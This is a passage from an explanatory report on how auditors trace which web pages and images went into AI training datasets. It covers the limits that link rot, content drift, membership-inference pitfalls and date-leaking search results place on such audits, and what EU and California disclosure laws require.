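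Link rot did not cause this gap, and the page addresses may still be recoverable. Common Crawl's metadata files list the links on each captured page, so an auditor could search those files for the image's address even if the museum's site has closed. But CommonPool draws on captures from 2014 to 2022, so the search would cover many releases with billions of pages each. The search might also find the photograph on a dozen pages with different terms, and CommonPool does not record which page supplied the entry.

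Even the right page may not show who owns the photograph. The museum could be displaying it under a licence from the photographer. Lee and colleagues treated whoever put an image on a page as its owner, because tracing the real owners would have been extremely difficult.

### Résumés with no known uploader

A privacy audit shows how an image can identify a person without revealing how it got online. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Rachel Hong and colleagues downloaded the 12.8-million-entry release in April 2025 and used text-recognition software to look for résumés and cover letters. This turned up 3,634 images, and 805 remained after the researchers removed illegible, fake and irrelevant ones. They then looked for the people named in those 805 and found 168 matches, counting a match only if a LinkedIn profile or news article shared at least three details with the document, such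 as a job title, a city or a graduation year.

The release is a random 0.1% sample of CommonPool, so the researchers estimate that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. Some of the documents included home addresses, passport numbers or children's birth dates.

The researchers knew who these 168 people were, but often could not tell who had uploaded the documents. Three domains belonging to large image services (bing.net, pinimg.com and slidesharecdn.com) held 134 of the documents. A job seeker may have posted the résumé, or someone else may have copied it from another site. Separately, the team traced a military document containing a person's US social security number to a social media account in that person's name. CommonPool's link led to a copy on a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed the document from the dataset.

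The upload dates were also uncertain. The Wayback Machine had records for only 70 of the 168 résumé addresses. The earliest record of an image shows that it was online by then, but the owner may have uploaded it years before.

Dead links also lowered the count, because 21.4% of the 12.8 million addresses failed to download. If résumés had been equally common among the missing images, the middle of the estimate would rise from 168,000 to about 214,000. The true correction is probably smaller, because entries whose captions mentioned résumés failed much less often than average. Entries whose captions mentioned invoices, credit cards or social security numbers failed slightly more often than average.

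Some of the missing images were still online. The server refused access in 19% of the failures, and some of these images opened normally when the researchers tried them by hand.

### Identifying images after their links have died

In the Stanford Internet Observatory's 2023 audit of LAION-5B, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) tried to measure how much child sexual abuse material (CSAM) was in the dataset and had to deal with dead links. The researchers did not view any of this material, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

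The audit began with entries that LAION's software had rated as most likely to be sexually explicit. The team sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image, computes a perceptual hash and compares it with hashes of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. The team then used LAION's embeddings to find entries similar to the confirmed ones, which gave them hundreds of thousands more to check with PhotoDNA. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety organization, searched for abuse images not yet in any database, and the Canadian centre reviewed the classifier's top results.

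All these checks except the embedding search needed an image that was still online. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the addresses his team checked were already dead. The team had one method that could work without the image, which was to compare exact hashes in the dataset's metadata with hashes of known material from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. But an exact hash misses any copy that a website has resized or compressed.

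The audit found 1,008 live links to confirmed or likely abuse images. The report calls its results a "significant undercount" because, according to IT World Canada, the databases of known images were incomplete, live content had disappeared, the team had no access to LAION's original images, and classifiers for unsafe content were not very accurate.

Thiel told Hendrix that the real number of abuse images was probably at least 30% higher because of the missing content. If 30% of the links were dead and had led to abuse images at the same rate as the live ones, the real number would be about 43% higher (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Links to abuse images probably die faster than others, because child protection groups work to get the images taken offline. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the real number was two to five times the number found.

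LAION later made its own count without opening any links. In early 2023 it had computed a hash for each image to protect the dataset against tampering. In 2024 it compared those hashes with more than 16 million from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with others from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008, and concluded that the other 1,228 were very likely dead.

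LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and says it refutes claims that the dataset had many thousands of such links. But it is an upper bound only for exact copies of images those organizations already knew about, so it excludes unknown images and most altered copies. It is also 2.2 times Stanford's count, which is within Thiel's range. LAION did not test whether the 1,228 links were dead. It got them by subtracting Stanford's live links from its own matches, so some of them may be live links that Stanford's search missed.

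A developer that kept the images it downloaded in 2022 could have scanned every file, including those whose links later stopped working. Outside auditors had to rely on the hashes and on what was still online.

Hashes can also help an owner trace an image, because CommonPool's list includes one for each picture. If the museum still has the file it once put online, it can compute the file's hash and search the list for it, even if the web address has changed or no longer works. A match would be strong evidence that CommonPool's makers had downloaded that exact file, but finding no match would prove little, because image hosts often alter the files they serve.

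### What the owner allowed at the time

Terms of service and robots.txt files change, so you can't tell from the current versions what an owner allowed in the past. In the smaller sample, Lee and colleagues found 538,431 images, about a quarter of those from the top 50 domains, on servers whose robots.txt completely barred GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. CommonPool's makers had finished downloading by March 2023, before OpenAI introduced GPTBot that summer. No rule naming GPTBot can have been in force then, although some servers may already have banned all crawlers.

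Bans on Common Crawl's CCBot, which covered 313,920 of the images, are harder to interpret. Because CCBot obeys robots.txt, Lee and colleagues suggest that owners added these bans after Common Crawl had archived their pages. That is possible, but the researchers checked the robots.txt of the server that stored the image file, and CCBot only had to fetch the page that displayed the image. If the page was on a different server, the image's server could have barred CCBot all along and Common Crawl would still have recorded the image's address.

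A URL-list dataset also has several relevant dates, because Common Crawl captured a page, CommonPool's makers later downloaded the image, and each new user downloads it again. An owner may have permitted the first copy and refused the others. CommonPool's standard download program ignores robots.txt, but it does obey a refusal that the server sends with an individual image, which stopped about 51,000 downloads in Hong's audit.

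The audit also found that one image host, specsserver.com, supplied 0.4% of CommonPool's entries, but none of its images in the sample would download. Its website now shows a login screen, and there is no way to tell from the current site when the owner added it. If the login was already there when CommonPool's makers collected the images, the images may not have been legally public. If the owner added it later, the images were public at the time and the owner has since restricted them.

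In the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, LAION argues that Common Crawl follows each site's robots.txt file, "thus users consent to their sites being crawled". This is a weak argument for the images, because permission to crawl a page does not necessarily cover a picture on another server. LAION also acknowledges in the datasheet that people in a photograph may not have agreed to its upload.

Archived copies can help establish what rules websites set for crawlers in the past. For their study of crawling restrictions, Longpre and colleagues gathered monthly copies from the Wayback Machine for January 2016 to April 2024. Among the largest sources of C4, about 20% had no robots.txt file in 2016 and about 80% had no terms of service. Both shares later fell to nearly zero. The early figures may be slightly too high because the archive had gaps and may be missing some files. The researchers do not claim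 that a site without restrictions had given consent.

This method works best for a corpus with a single crawl date. All of C4's pages come from April 2019, so an auditor needs each site's rules for only one month. RefinedWeb, another corpus in the study, contains pages from 2008 to February 2023, so the auditor would first have to find out when Common Crawl captured each one.

Matching copies of a robots.txt file from before and after the crawl suggest what the rules were in between, as with the text of a page. But if the museum's file allowed CCBot in February 2019 and barred it in June, the auditor cannot tell from those copies whether the ban came before or after the April crawl. The robots.txt files that Common Crawl has published since 2016 can answer this, because they show what the server sent to CCBot at the time.

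Terms of service are harder to date than robots.txt files because they are ordinary web pages, which Common Crawl may not have captured. Longpre and colleagues found that a site's terms and its robots.txt often disagree, so an auditor needs both. If a publisher has excluded its whole site from the Wayback Machine, its old terms are hidden there along with its articles.

### Matching a model's output to a stored corpus

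Tracing is much easier when the developer has stored the text with its web addresses. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the complete training data of the Allen Institute's Olmo models for exact matches with a model's answer. The tool covered three models at its release, and the largest model's training data contained 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

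The tool is fast because of an index called a suffix array. This lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. If the whole corpus were "the engine pumped the water", the index would look like this:

| Position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 2 | engine pumped the water |
| 3 | pumped the water |
| 1 | the engine pumped the water |
| 4 | the water |
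| 5 | water |

The list is sorted, so passages that begin with the same words are next to each other. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, determines which half the phrase belongs in, and repeats the step on that half. Each step halves what is left to search, so searching trillions of positions takes only about 40 steps.

Suppose a model writes "the engine drained". This phrase is not in the corpus, but alphabetically it belongs between "pumped the water" and "the engine pumped the water". The longest match must begin at one of those two neighbours. Only the second shares any opening words with the phrase, so the longest match is "the engine". The program therefore needs only one search for each starting point in the model's answer, instead of trying every possible length.

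OLMoTrace does this for every token in the answer. It discards matches that run past the end of a sentence, cut a word in half or lie inside a longer match. To choose which of the others to show, it estimates how unusual each match is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data:

*P*(match) = *p*(*t*₁) × *p*(*t*₂) × … × *p*(*t*ₙ)

Long matches and matches with rare words score low. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring matches, one for every 20 tokens in the answer. For each match, it retrieves up to ten documents, picking ten at random if there are more, and ranks them by how closely their words fit the user's question and the model's answer.

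The user sees the answer with the matching passages highlighted, next to excerpts from the documents. For most documents from the first and largest stage of training, the tool also gives the address of the original web page. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds.

OLMoTrace searches stored text, so if Olmo repeated a distinctive sentence from the museum's page, the tool could find it even after the museum had closed its website. But if the developer had removed the museum's version as a duplicate and kept a hobby site's copy, the tool would return the hobby site's address. An auditor would also need an archived copy of the site's terms to find out what the owner had allowed.

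### Why a match does not show influence

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model produced them because of that document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the results as causes of the answer or as citations for it. In one of their examples, a model solves a math competition problem, and the tool finds in the training data the line of the calculation that works out how many ways there are to choose 4 things from 10. The model may have memorized that line, or it could have learned the formula from thousands of other examples.

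Showing that a document influenced an answer would require retraining the model without that document and comparing the results. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining, but they need too much computation to use on trillions of tokens. Removing one document might also change nothing if the corpus contained a hundred similar ones.

The documents are not always relevant either. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge the top-ranked documents, and it rated 63% of them relevant to the conversation. The rest contained the same words but were too general or about something else.

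A model may also have drawn on a document even when there is no long match, because small changes in wording break an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with changed variable and function names. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Each new name split the match into short pieces that many other documents also contained.

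OLMoTrace would work for any language model whose provider has the complete training data. A company that keeps its corpus private could run it on its own models, but an outside auditor could not.

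## Checking whether test questions were in the training data

A model may score well on a test because its training data contained the questions, or even the answers. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, looked for signs of this in C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions. Yi 6B, a multilingual model, correctly answered 67% of the questions they couldn't find in Common Crawl and 81% of those they found there on a page with the answer. The second group doesn't seem to have been easier, because Mistral 7B, a mainly English model, did slightly worse on it than on the first.

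The direct way to check for contamination is to search the training corpus for runs of words from the test. Developers have used different rules:

| Model | A test question counts as contaminated if |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | it shares a run of 8 to 13 words with the corpus, depending on the test |
| PaLM (Google) | at least 70% of its eight-word runs appear in the corpus |
| GPT-4 | it shares a string of at least 50 characters with the corpus |
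| Llama 2 (Meta) | enough of its tokens match passages in the corpus, with a few mismatches allowed |

All of these rules require access to the training corpus. Anyone can apply them to a published corpus, such as Olmo's, but for most other models outsiders have only what the developer chooses to report. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI's check of GPT-4 left out the later stages of training, and that Meta gave contamination figures for only two of the more than 20 tests it used on Llama 2.

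### Searching the live web instead

Li and colleagues devised a way to check for test questions without access to the corpus. They combined each multiple-choice question with its correct answer in one sentence and searched for that sentence with Bing. They compared the sentence with the pages Bing returned, using a similarity score that tolerates small changes in wording. If a page matched, they looked up its address in Common Crawl's index. The index files they needed took up 2.5 terabytes, while Common Crawl publishes about 20 terabytes of data every month. The Bing searches cost about $900.

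For October 2020 to October 2023, this method flagged 1.1% of the questions in Winogrande, whose makers wrote them from scratch. It flagged 29.1% of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and 45.8% of C-Eval.

The researchers also compared their results for Llama 2 with Meta's. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they flagged 8.3% of the questions and Meta flagged 8.4%. On MMLU, they flagged 8.7% and Meta flagged 11%. The totals are close, but the two checks may have flagged different questions. Lost pages may explain part of the difference on MMLU, although the checks also used different matching rules.

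Web decay affects the first step of this method. Common Crawl keeps its capture of a page after the page goes offline, but a search engine mostly returns pages that are online now. The auditor therefore never learns which address to look up, and counts the question as clean. Searching the full text of Common Crawl would solve this, but it would cost more and still miss anything a developer had collected privately.

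Lost pages can also make contamination seem to grow faster than it does. Li and colleagues report that MMLU contamination rose rapidly, from 8.7% for pages dated 2017–2020 to 29.1% for pages from the following three years. But they searched for both groups of pages in 2023 or later, when about 30% of the earlier pages were dead, judging by Pew's sample. If each leaked question had been on just one page, correcting for the dead pages would raise the earlier figure to about 12% (8.7 / 0.7). Decay could therefore account for only a small part of the increase.

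A list of known sources also goes out of date. The MMLU team published a list of web addresses for developers to keep out of their training data. Li and colleagues found that it covered only 1.5% of the contaminated questions they had detected. Blocking every domain on the list would have excluded 21%. The listed links had expired, and the questions had spread to other sites.

Nobody can now repeat the study exactly, because Microsoft retired its public Bing Search API on August 11, 2025. An auditor could use another search engine, but a different result might only reflect that engine's coverage.

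*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) compiles 566 entries from many researchers on 91 test datasets. About a quarter of the entries report no contamination. These are strong evidence if the researchers searched the actual training corpus, but much weaker evidence if they searched the live web.

### How lost pages produce false all-clears

Suppose that a test question was on *k* pages when the developer's crawler visited, and that an auditor can recover each page with probability *r*. If pages disappear independently of one another, the auditor misses the question only when all *k* pages are lost:

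*P*(miss) = (1 − *r*)^*k*

One possible value for *r* is 36%, the share of its web pages that the RefinedGAW trial recovered. A stricter value is 9%, the share it recovered with nearly the same text.

| Pages with the question | Chance of a miss if *r* = 0.36 | Chance of a miss if *r* = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 91% |
| 2 | 41% | 83% |
| 3 | 26% | 75% |
| 5 | 11% | 62% |
| 10 | 1% | 39% |

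The right value for those pages is probably between the two, because a page can change a lot and still contain the question. Other kinds of websites may also lose pages at a different rate from German university websites.

If 300 of a test's 1,000 questions had leaked, each on one page, an auditor with *r* = 0.36 would find about 108 of them and report 11% contamination instead of 30%. The auditor would count the other 192 among the 892 "clean" questions, and so would also underestimate the effect of contamination on scores. If the model did ten percentage points better on leaked questions than on clean ones, the auditor would measure a difference of only about eight points.

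In practice, pages on the same site often disappear together, because the domain expires or a new robots.txt rule bars crawlers from the whole site. In the RefinedGAW trial, missing domains and robots.txt rules accounted for the loss of about 34% of the web pages. Suppose that a whole site is lost with probability 0.34, and that each page on a surviving site can be recovered with probability 0.545. The overall recovery rate is again 36%. But if all three copies of a question were on one site, the chance of missing it would be

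0.34 + 0.66 × (1 − 0.545)³ ≈ 0.40

instead of 0.26. Even with a hundred copies on that site, the chance could not fall below 34%.

Li and colleagues found that most of the contaminated HellaSwag questions came from a small number of domains. If a site that hosted a test's whole answer key closes, an auditor may miss hundreds of questions at once.

### Testing the model instead of the corpus

Membership inference seems to avoid the problem, because the auditor examines the model and doesn't need the corpus. Most methods start from the model's loss on a text, which measures how poorly the model predicts each token from the ones before it:

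*L*(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Training lowers a model's loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. But the loss is also low on simple, repetitive texts, even ones the model wasn't trained on. One common method therefore divides the loss by the text's compressed size, which is smaller for repetitive texts.

To test a method, researchers need items that were in the training data (members) and items that were not (non-members). A standard measure of success is the AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

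Link rot makes it hard to be sure which examples were in a model's training data. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* introduced LAION-mi, a test set for Stable Diffusion. About 10% of its links were dead, and the researchers could not rule out that some of the working links had been dead when the model's developers tried them.

Finding non-members was even harder, because nobody had set aside part of LAION-5B for testing. The researchers took images with non-English captions and machine-translated the captions. They discarded about three quarters of these images because the training data seemed to contain copies of them. Then they chose members whose captions resembled the translated ones. The best method identified only 2.5% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. On a model the researchers had trained further on 633 Pokémon pictures,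 one method identified 99.5% of those pictures at the same error rate.

Even the 2.5% may not reflect anything the model learned. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) identified 8.9% of LAION-mi's members at the same error rate without using the model. Their program looked only for words and phrases that were more common in members' captions.

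### When the test measures dates

Many studies of language models used old web pages as members and new ones as non-members. The model can't have seen the new pages, but they also differ from the old ones in topic. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das and colleagues identified 94.7% of the members from the words on each page alone, while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. The best published method that used a model had identified 43.2%.

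A one-month gap can be enough to distinguish two groups of documents. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those posted in February to contain either "GPT-4", the name of a model released that March, or a file label for a conference with a March deadline.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, used Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, to measure how much dates matter. Their best method had an AUC of 0.58 on the largest model when members and non-members came from the same Wikipedia snapshot. The AUC rose to 0.80 when they replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards.

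As a control, *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared Wikipedia articles that the Pile's makers had held back from training with articles from after 2023. Pythia had trained on neither group, but the methods for detecting training data still told the two apart, so they were detecting when the articles were written rather than whether Pythia had trained on them.

Web decay may encourage this mistake, because an auditor who can't find old pages known to be absent from the corpus may use new ones, which are easy to collect. Link rot could add another difference between the groups, because only the more durable old pages still work.

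*Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024) found clear differences in vocabulary between members and non-members in every released dataset of this kind it examined. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (November 2026), a review of about 50 other publications, reported that researchers were still using such datasets.

### Fairer tests and weaker results

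Newer studies have found ways to match the two groups. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of Pythia saved partway through training. It counted text the model had already processed as members and text the model had not yet reached as non-members. Pythia's developers had shuffled the data, so the groups did not differ in date or subject. None of the six methods did significantly better than guessing on any of the five Pythia models, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51.

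Stronger methods do somewhat better, but an outside auditor can't easily use them. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, each on a random half of a collection of texts from C4. For each text, they could compare the loss of models trained on it with the loss of models that weren't. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when models were trained on each text once, which is common in large training runs. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the team halved the dataset and used each text twice. To do this for a commercial model, an auditor would need a similar corpus, the training recipe and enough computing power to train many copies.

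The most recent test set, from October 2026, uses the published training data of Olmo 2. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members by length and vocabulary, and by date and quality where they could. They also rejected any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-word runs with the training data. The best of 18 methods reached an average AUC of 0.68. Curated math problems were much easier to detect than other kinds of text, which is encouraging for contamination checks because many tests contain similar problems. But when the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42. An auditor needs an open corpus to build a test set this carefully, and could search that corpus for the test questions directly instead.

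Content drift can also hide the fact that a text was in the training data, because even small edits can affect the test. Duan and colleagues took texts that Pythia had trained on and replaced one token in each with a random token. Their best method, set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of texts outside the training data, flagged fewer than 1% of the edited texts. A random token stands out more than a normal correction would, so they also tried replacing 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning. The method then flagged 4% of the edited scientific papers and 8% of the edited Wikipedia articles. If the museum has reworded its page since the crawl, testing today's version could therefore suggest that the model was not trained on the page, even if it was.

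### Why a low loss is not proof

Even a method that worked well in the laboratory could not show that a particular company had trained on the museum's page. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the museum would have to show how often a model that had not trained on the page would have such a low loss on it. Measuring that would require retraining the company's model many times without the page. Using similar pages for comparison does not solve the problem, because other sites may quote the museum's paragraphs once they are published, and a model could learn the wording from those sites.

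Zhang and colleagues say that a random mark placed on the page before the crawl can provide proof. The museum could add a number chosen at random from *N* possible ones. Later, it would compute the model's loss on all *N* numbers and rank them. If the model never trained on the mark, the chance that the museum's number is among the *k* lowest is at most

*k* / *N*

With 1,000 possible numbers, the chance of the museum's number having the lowest loss by luck would be at most 1 in 1,000. The museum could run this test after its website had closed, as long as it could prove which number it had used and that it had chosen it at random.

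For a page without a mark, the best evidence would be the model reproducing a long passage word for word. The museum would need a copy of the original text to recognize the passage.

### Using old versions to date a model's knowledge

Content drift can help an auditor who has a record of the changes. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it is lowest for the text the model predicts best. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average showed which version of Wikipedia the model fit best.

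Three models trained on the Pile, including Pythia, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from about March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's developers had included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but RedPajama's models matched versions from around the middle of 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that this was because more than 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023, mostly through Common Crawl. The developers' duplicate removal had missed many of the extra copies.

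The method can also reveal sources that a developer tried to exclude. Falcon's developers removed wikipedia.org from their web corpus. A model trained only on that corpus still had its lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from around January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles.

The results stayed consistent with as few as 100 articles, but not with 50, so an auditor needs a fairly large group of pages with dated versions. Wikipedia keeps every version, but for most other websites an auditor would depend on web archives, which often hold only a few captures of a page. The method also can't show that the model trained on any particular page, because it dates the collection as a whole.

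Gaps in an archive also limit the method. Cheng and colleagues ran a second test with New York Times articles from Common Crawl, which had stopped collecting the newspaper. The test articles ended in July 2020, so the researchers could use them only on models whose training data ended before 2021.

Developers' stated cutoff dates are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. It normally gave no date for a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in November 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They acknowledge that it could have guessed, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting.

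### Edited pages in tests of forecasting

Some AI systems search the web while taking a test, and an edited page can reveal an answer that was never in the training data. This is a serious problem for forecasting tests. Waiting for real events takes months or years, so researchers often use questions whose outcomes they already know and limit the system's searches to pages from before a certain date.

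Search engines don't enforce date limits reliably. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and asked only for pages from January to September of that year. One result was dated January 14 but mentioned the prize. The order of results can also reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 showed the city's Institute of Virology prominently, though it became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

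A larger study suggests that such leaks are common. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected about 39,000 pages from Google for 393 forecasting questions, with the date limit for each search set to the day the question opened. An AI model judged that 33% of the pages contained information from after that date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page strongly pointed to the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page directly gave the answer. With DuckDuckGo, these last two figures were higher, at 81% and 55%.

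Some pages had changed in their main text. A search for a question from 2021 returned a missile database first published in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches up to 2023. Other pages had an old article next to a list of recent headlines. The dates on the pages were not reliable either. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

Searches with older date limits leaked more, because pages had had more time to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

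El Lahib and colleagues measured how much this helps a forecaster using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Their AI model scored 0.24 with pages that contained no later information, the same as with no pages. With the pages that leaked most, it scored 0.11. The researchers tested only questions for which they had already found a page that gave the answer, 93 in total, so the average benefit across all questions would be smaller.

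Removing the leaky pages afterwards only partly solves the problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that an earlier version of an edited page may have pointed to the wrong outcome. Removing the page spares the system evidence that would have misled a forecaster at the time, which makes the system look better than it is. Leaks are also hard to recognize automatically. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which includes an audit of 2,272 search results, explains that a later date on a page may refer to an event that had happened or one that was only planned.

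Contamination searches may have the same weakness. Li and colleagues used Bing's date filter to match each model's training period, then checked that Common Crawl had the page's address, but did not open the captured copy. If someone had added a test question to an old page after the crawl, the researchers would have counted the question as contaminated even though the captured copy did not contain it.

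## What laws and court cases require developers to keep and show

Outsiders who can't search a developer's corpus must rely on what the developer discloses. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but neither law requires them to list the addresses of individual pages or to keep the data. A court can order a developer to let the other side's experts inspect its stored copy of the data, if that copy still exists.

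### What the EU summary has to contain

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which include the language models behind chatbots. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, even an open-source one, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. How much a developer has to disclose depends on where the data came from:

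| Source of the data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets, including Common Crawl releases | A name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the rest |
| The developer's own crawls | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the first and last month of collection, the kinds of site, and the largest domains |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, video or audio |
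| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services |

For its own crawls, a developer lists the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Each entry is a domain name, such as example.com, and page addresses are optional.

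A few domains usually supply much of a crawl, so the list can cover most of the content and still omit most of the websites. Suppose a developer scraped 10 million domains and the amount from each was inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth-largest supplied a tenth as much as the largest. A list of the top million would then cover about 86% of the content, but the owners of the other nine million would not find their domains on it.

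The domain list also leaves out everything that came through Common Crawl, because developers report its releases as public datasets. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind (text, for example) used for training. Olmo 3's developers started from 104 Common Crawl releases, which would average less than 1% each. The Commission forbids splitting a dataset to get under the threshold, but the template does not make clear whether a hundred monthly releases are one dataset or a hundred. If each release is a separate dataset, a developer could describe them all in general terms and name none. An auditor would then have the same problem as RedPajama's developers, who had to guess which releases Meta had used.

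The Commission argues that the Act calls for a summary, and that a list of individual works would go beyond that requirement and expose trade secrets. It recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that the summary does not list. This would help small websites most, but disclosure is voluntary.

### What an outsider could find with it

Suppose a summary lists the museum's domain and gives a collection period of March 2024 to November 2025. The museum learns that the developer trained on something from its site, but not whether this included the page about the steam engine. If the site has not changed since, an auditor can treat every page on it as a candidate. But as the museum deletes and rewrites pages, less of what the developer copied remains on the site. The auditor could check the Wayback Machine, but might find no capture from that period.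 And if the museum barred crawlers halfway through the period, the summary does not show whether the developer copied the site before or after the ban.

For a photograph, the listed domain may be that of the company storing the file, such as amazonaws.com, which would tell the museum nothing.

Links to datasets go out of date too. A developer that used LAION-5B could name and link to it, but LAION no longer offers the original list. If no link is available, the developer gives a general description with approximate collection dates, but may write "not known" for the dates.

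The template requires a developer that trains its model further on new data to update the summary, normally every six months, and to link to earlier versions. An auditor can then see what the developer disclosed at each stage, as long as those links keep working.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to publish took effect on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce it for another year. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, none of them from a major developer. They drew up 242 measures of a summary's quality, 46 of them for scraped data. Readers can use such measures to judge whether a domain list is complete in form and easy to use, but they would need access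 to the corpus to check that the list is true.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers had by then supplied only cursory information about their training data, or none, and that the Commission contacted those that had not published the form. A company that ignores a formal request gets a second one, and then risks a fine.

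The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Fines for a missing or faulty summary can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission's notice rules out checking work by work whether a developer used particular content. If the museum complained through the Office's new complaint tool, the Office could examine whether the summary followed the template, but it would not look for the steam engine in the training data. The Office's new whistleblower tool may be more useful, since an employee may know that a summary is false.

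Developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. They may leave gaps where information is no longer available or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, if they state and justify each gap. This exception is reasonable for a company that kept poor records before the law existed. But it also applies to the models that outsiders are least able to check, whose web sources have had the longest time to disappear.

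Under draft EU rules from October 2026, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Many of the web pages at issue could be gone by the end of such a long case.

The European Commission has left room for stronger rules. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), it promises to explore further ways for rights holders to get the information they need. It is also finishing a study of a registry where owners could refuse AI training by submitting a digital fingerprint of the work. Unlike a domain name, a fingerprint could identify the museum's photograph on any server.

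### California's law

California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The statute lists twelve items for the summary, including the datasets' sources or owners, the rough number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, and when the developer collected the data and first used it.

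*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, was trained on a particular drawing. The law may give the illustrator a dataset's source and collection period to check, but it does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

| Detail an auditor would want | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
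| Names of datasets | Large public ones | Sources or owners |
| Domain names | Top 10% of the developer's own crawls | Not required |
| Page addresses | Optional | Not required |
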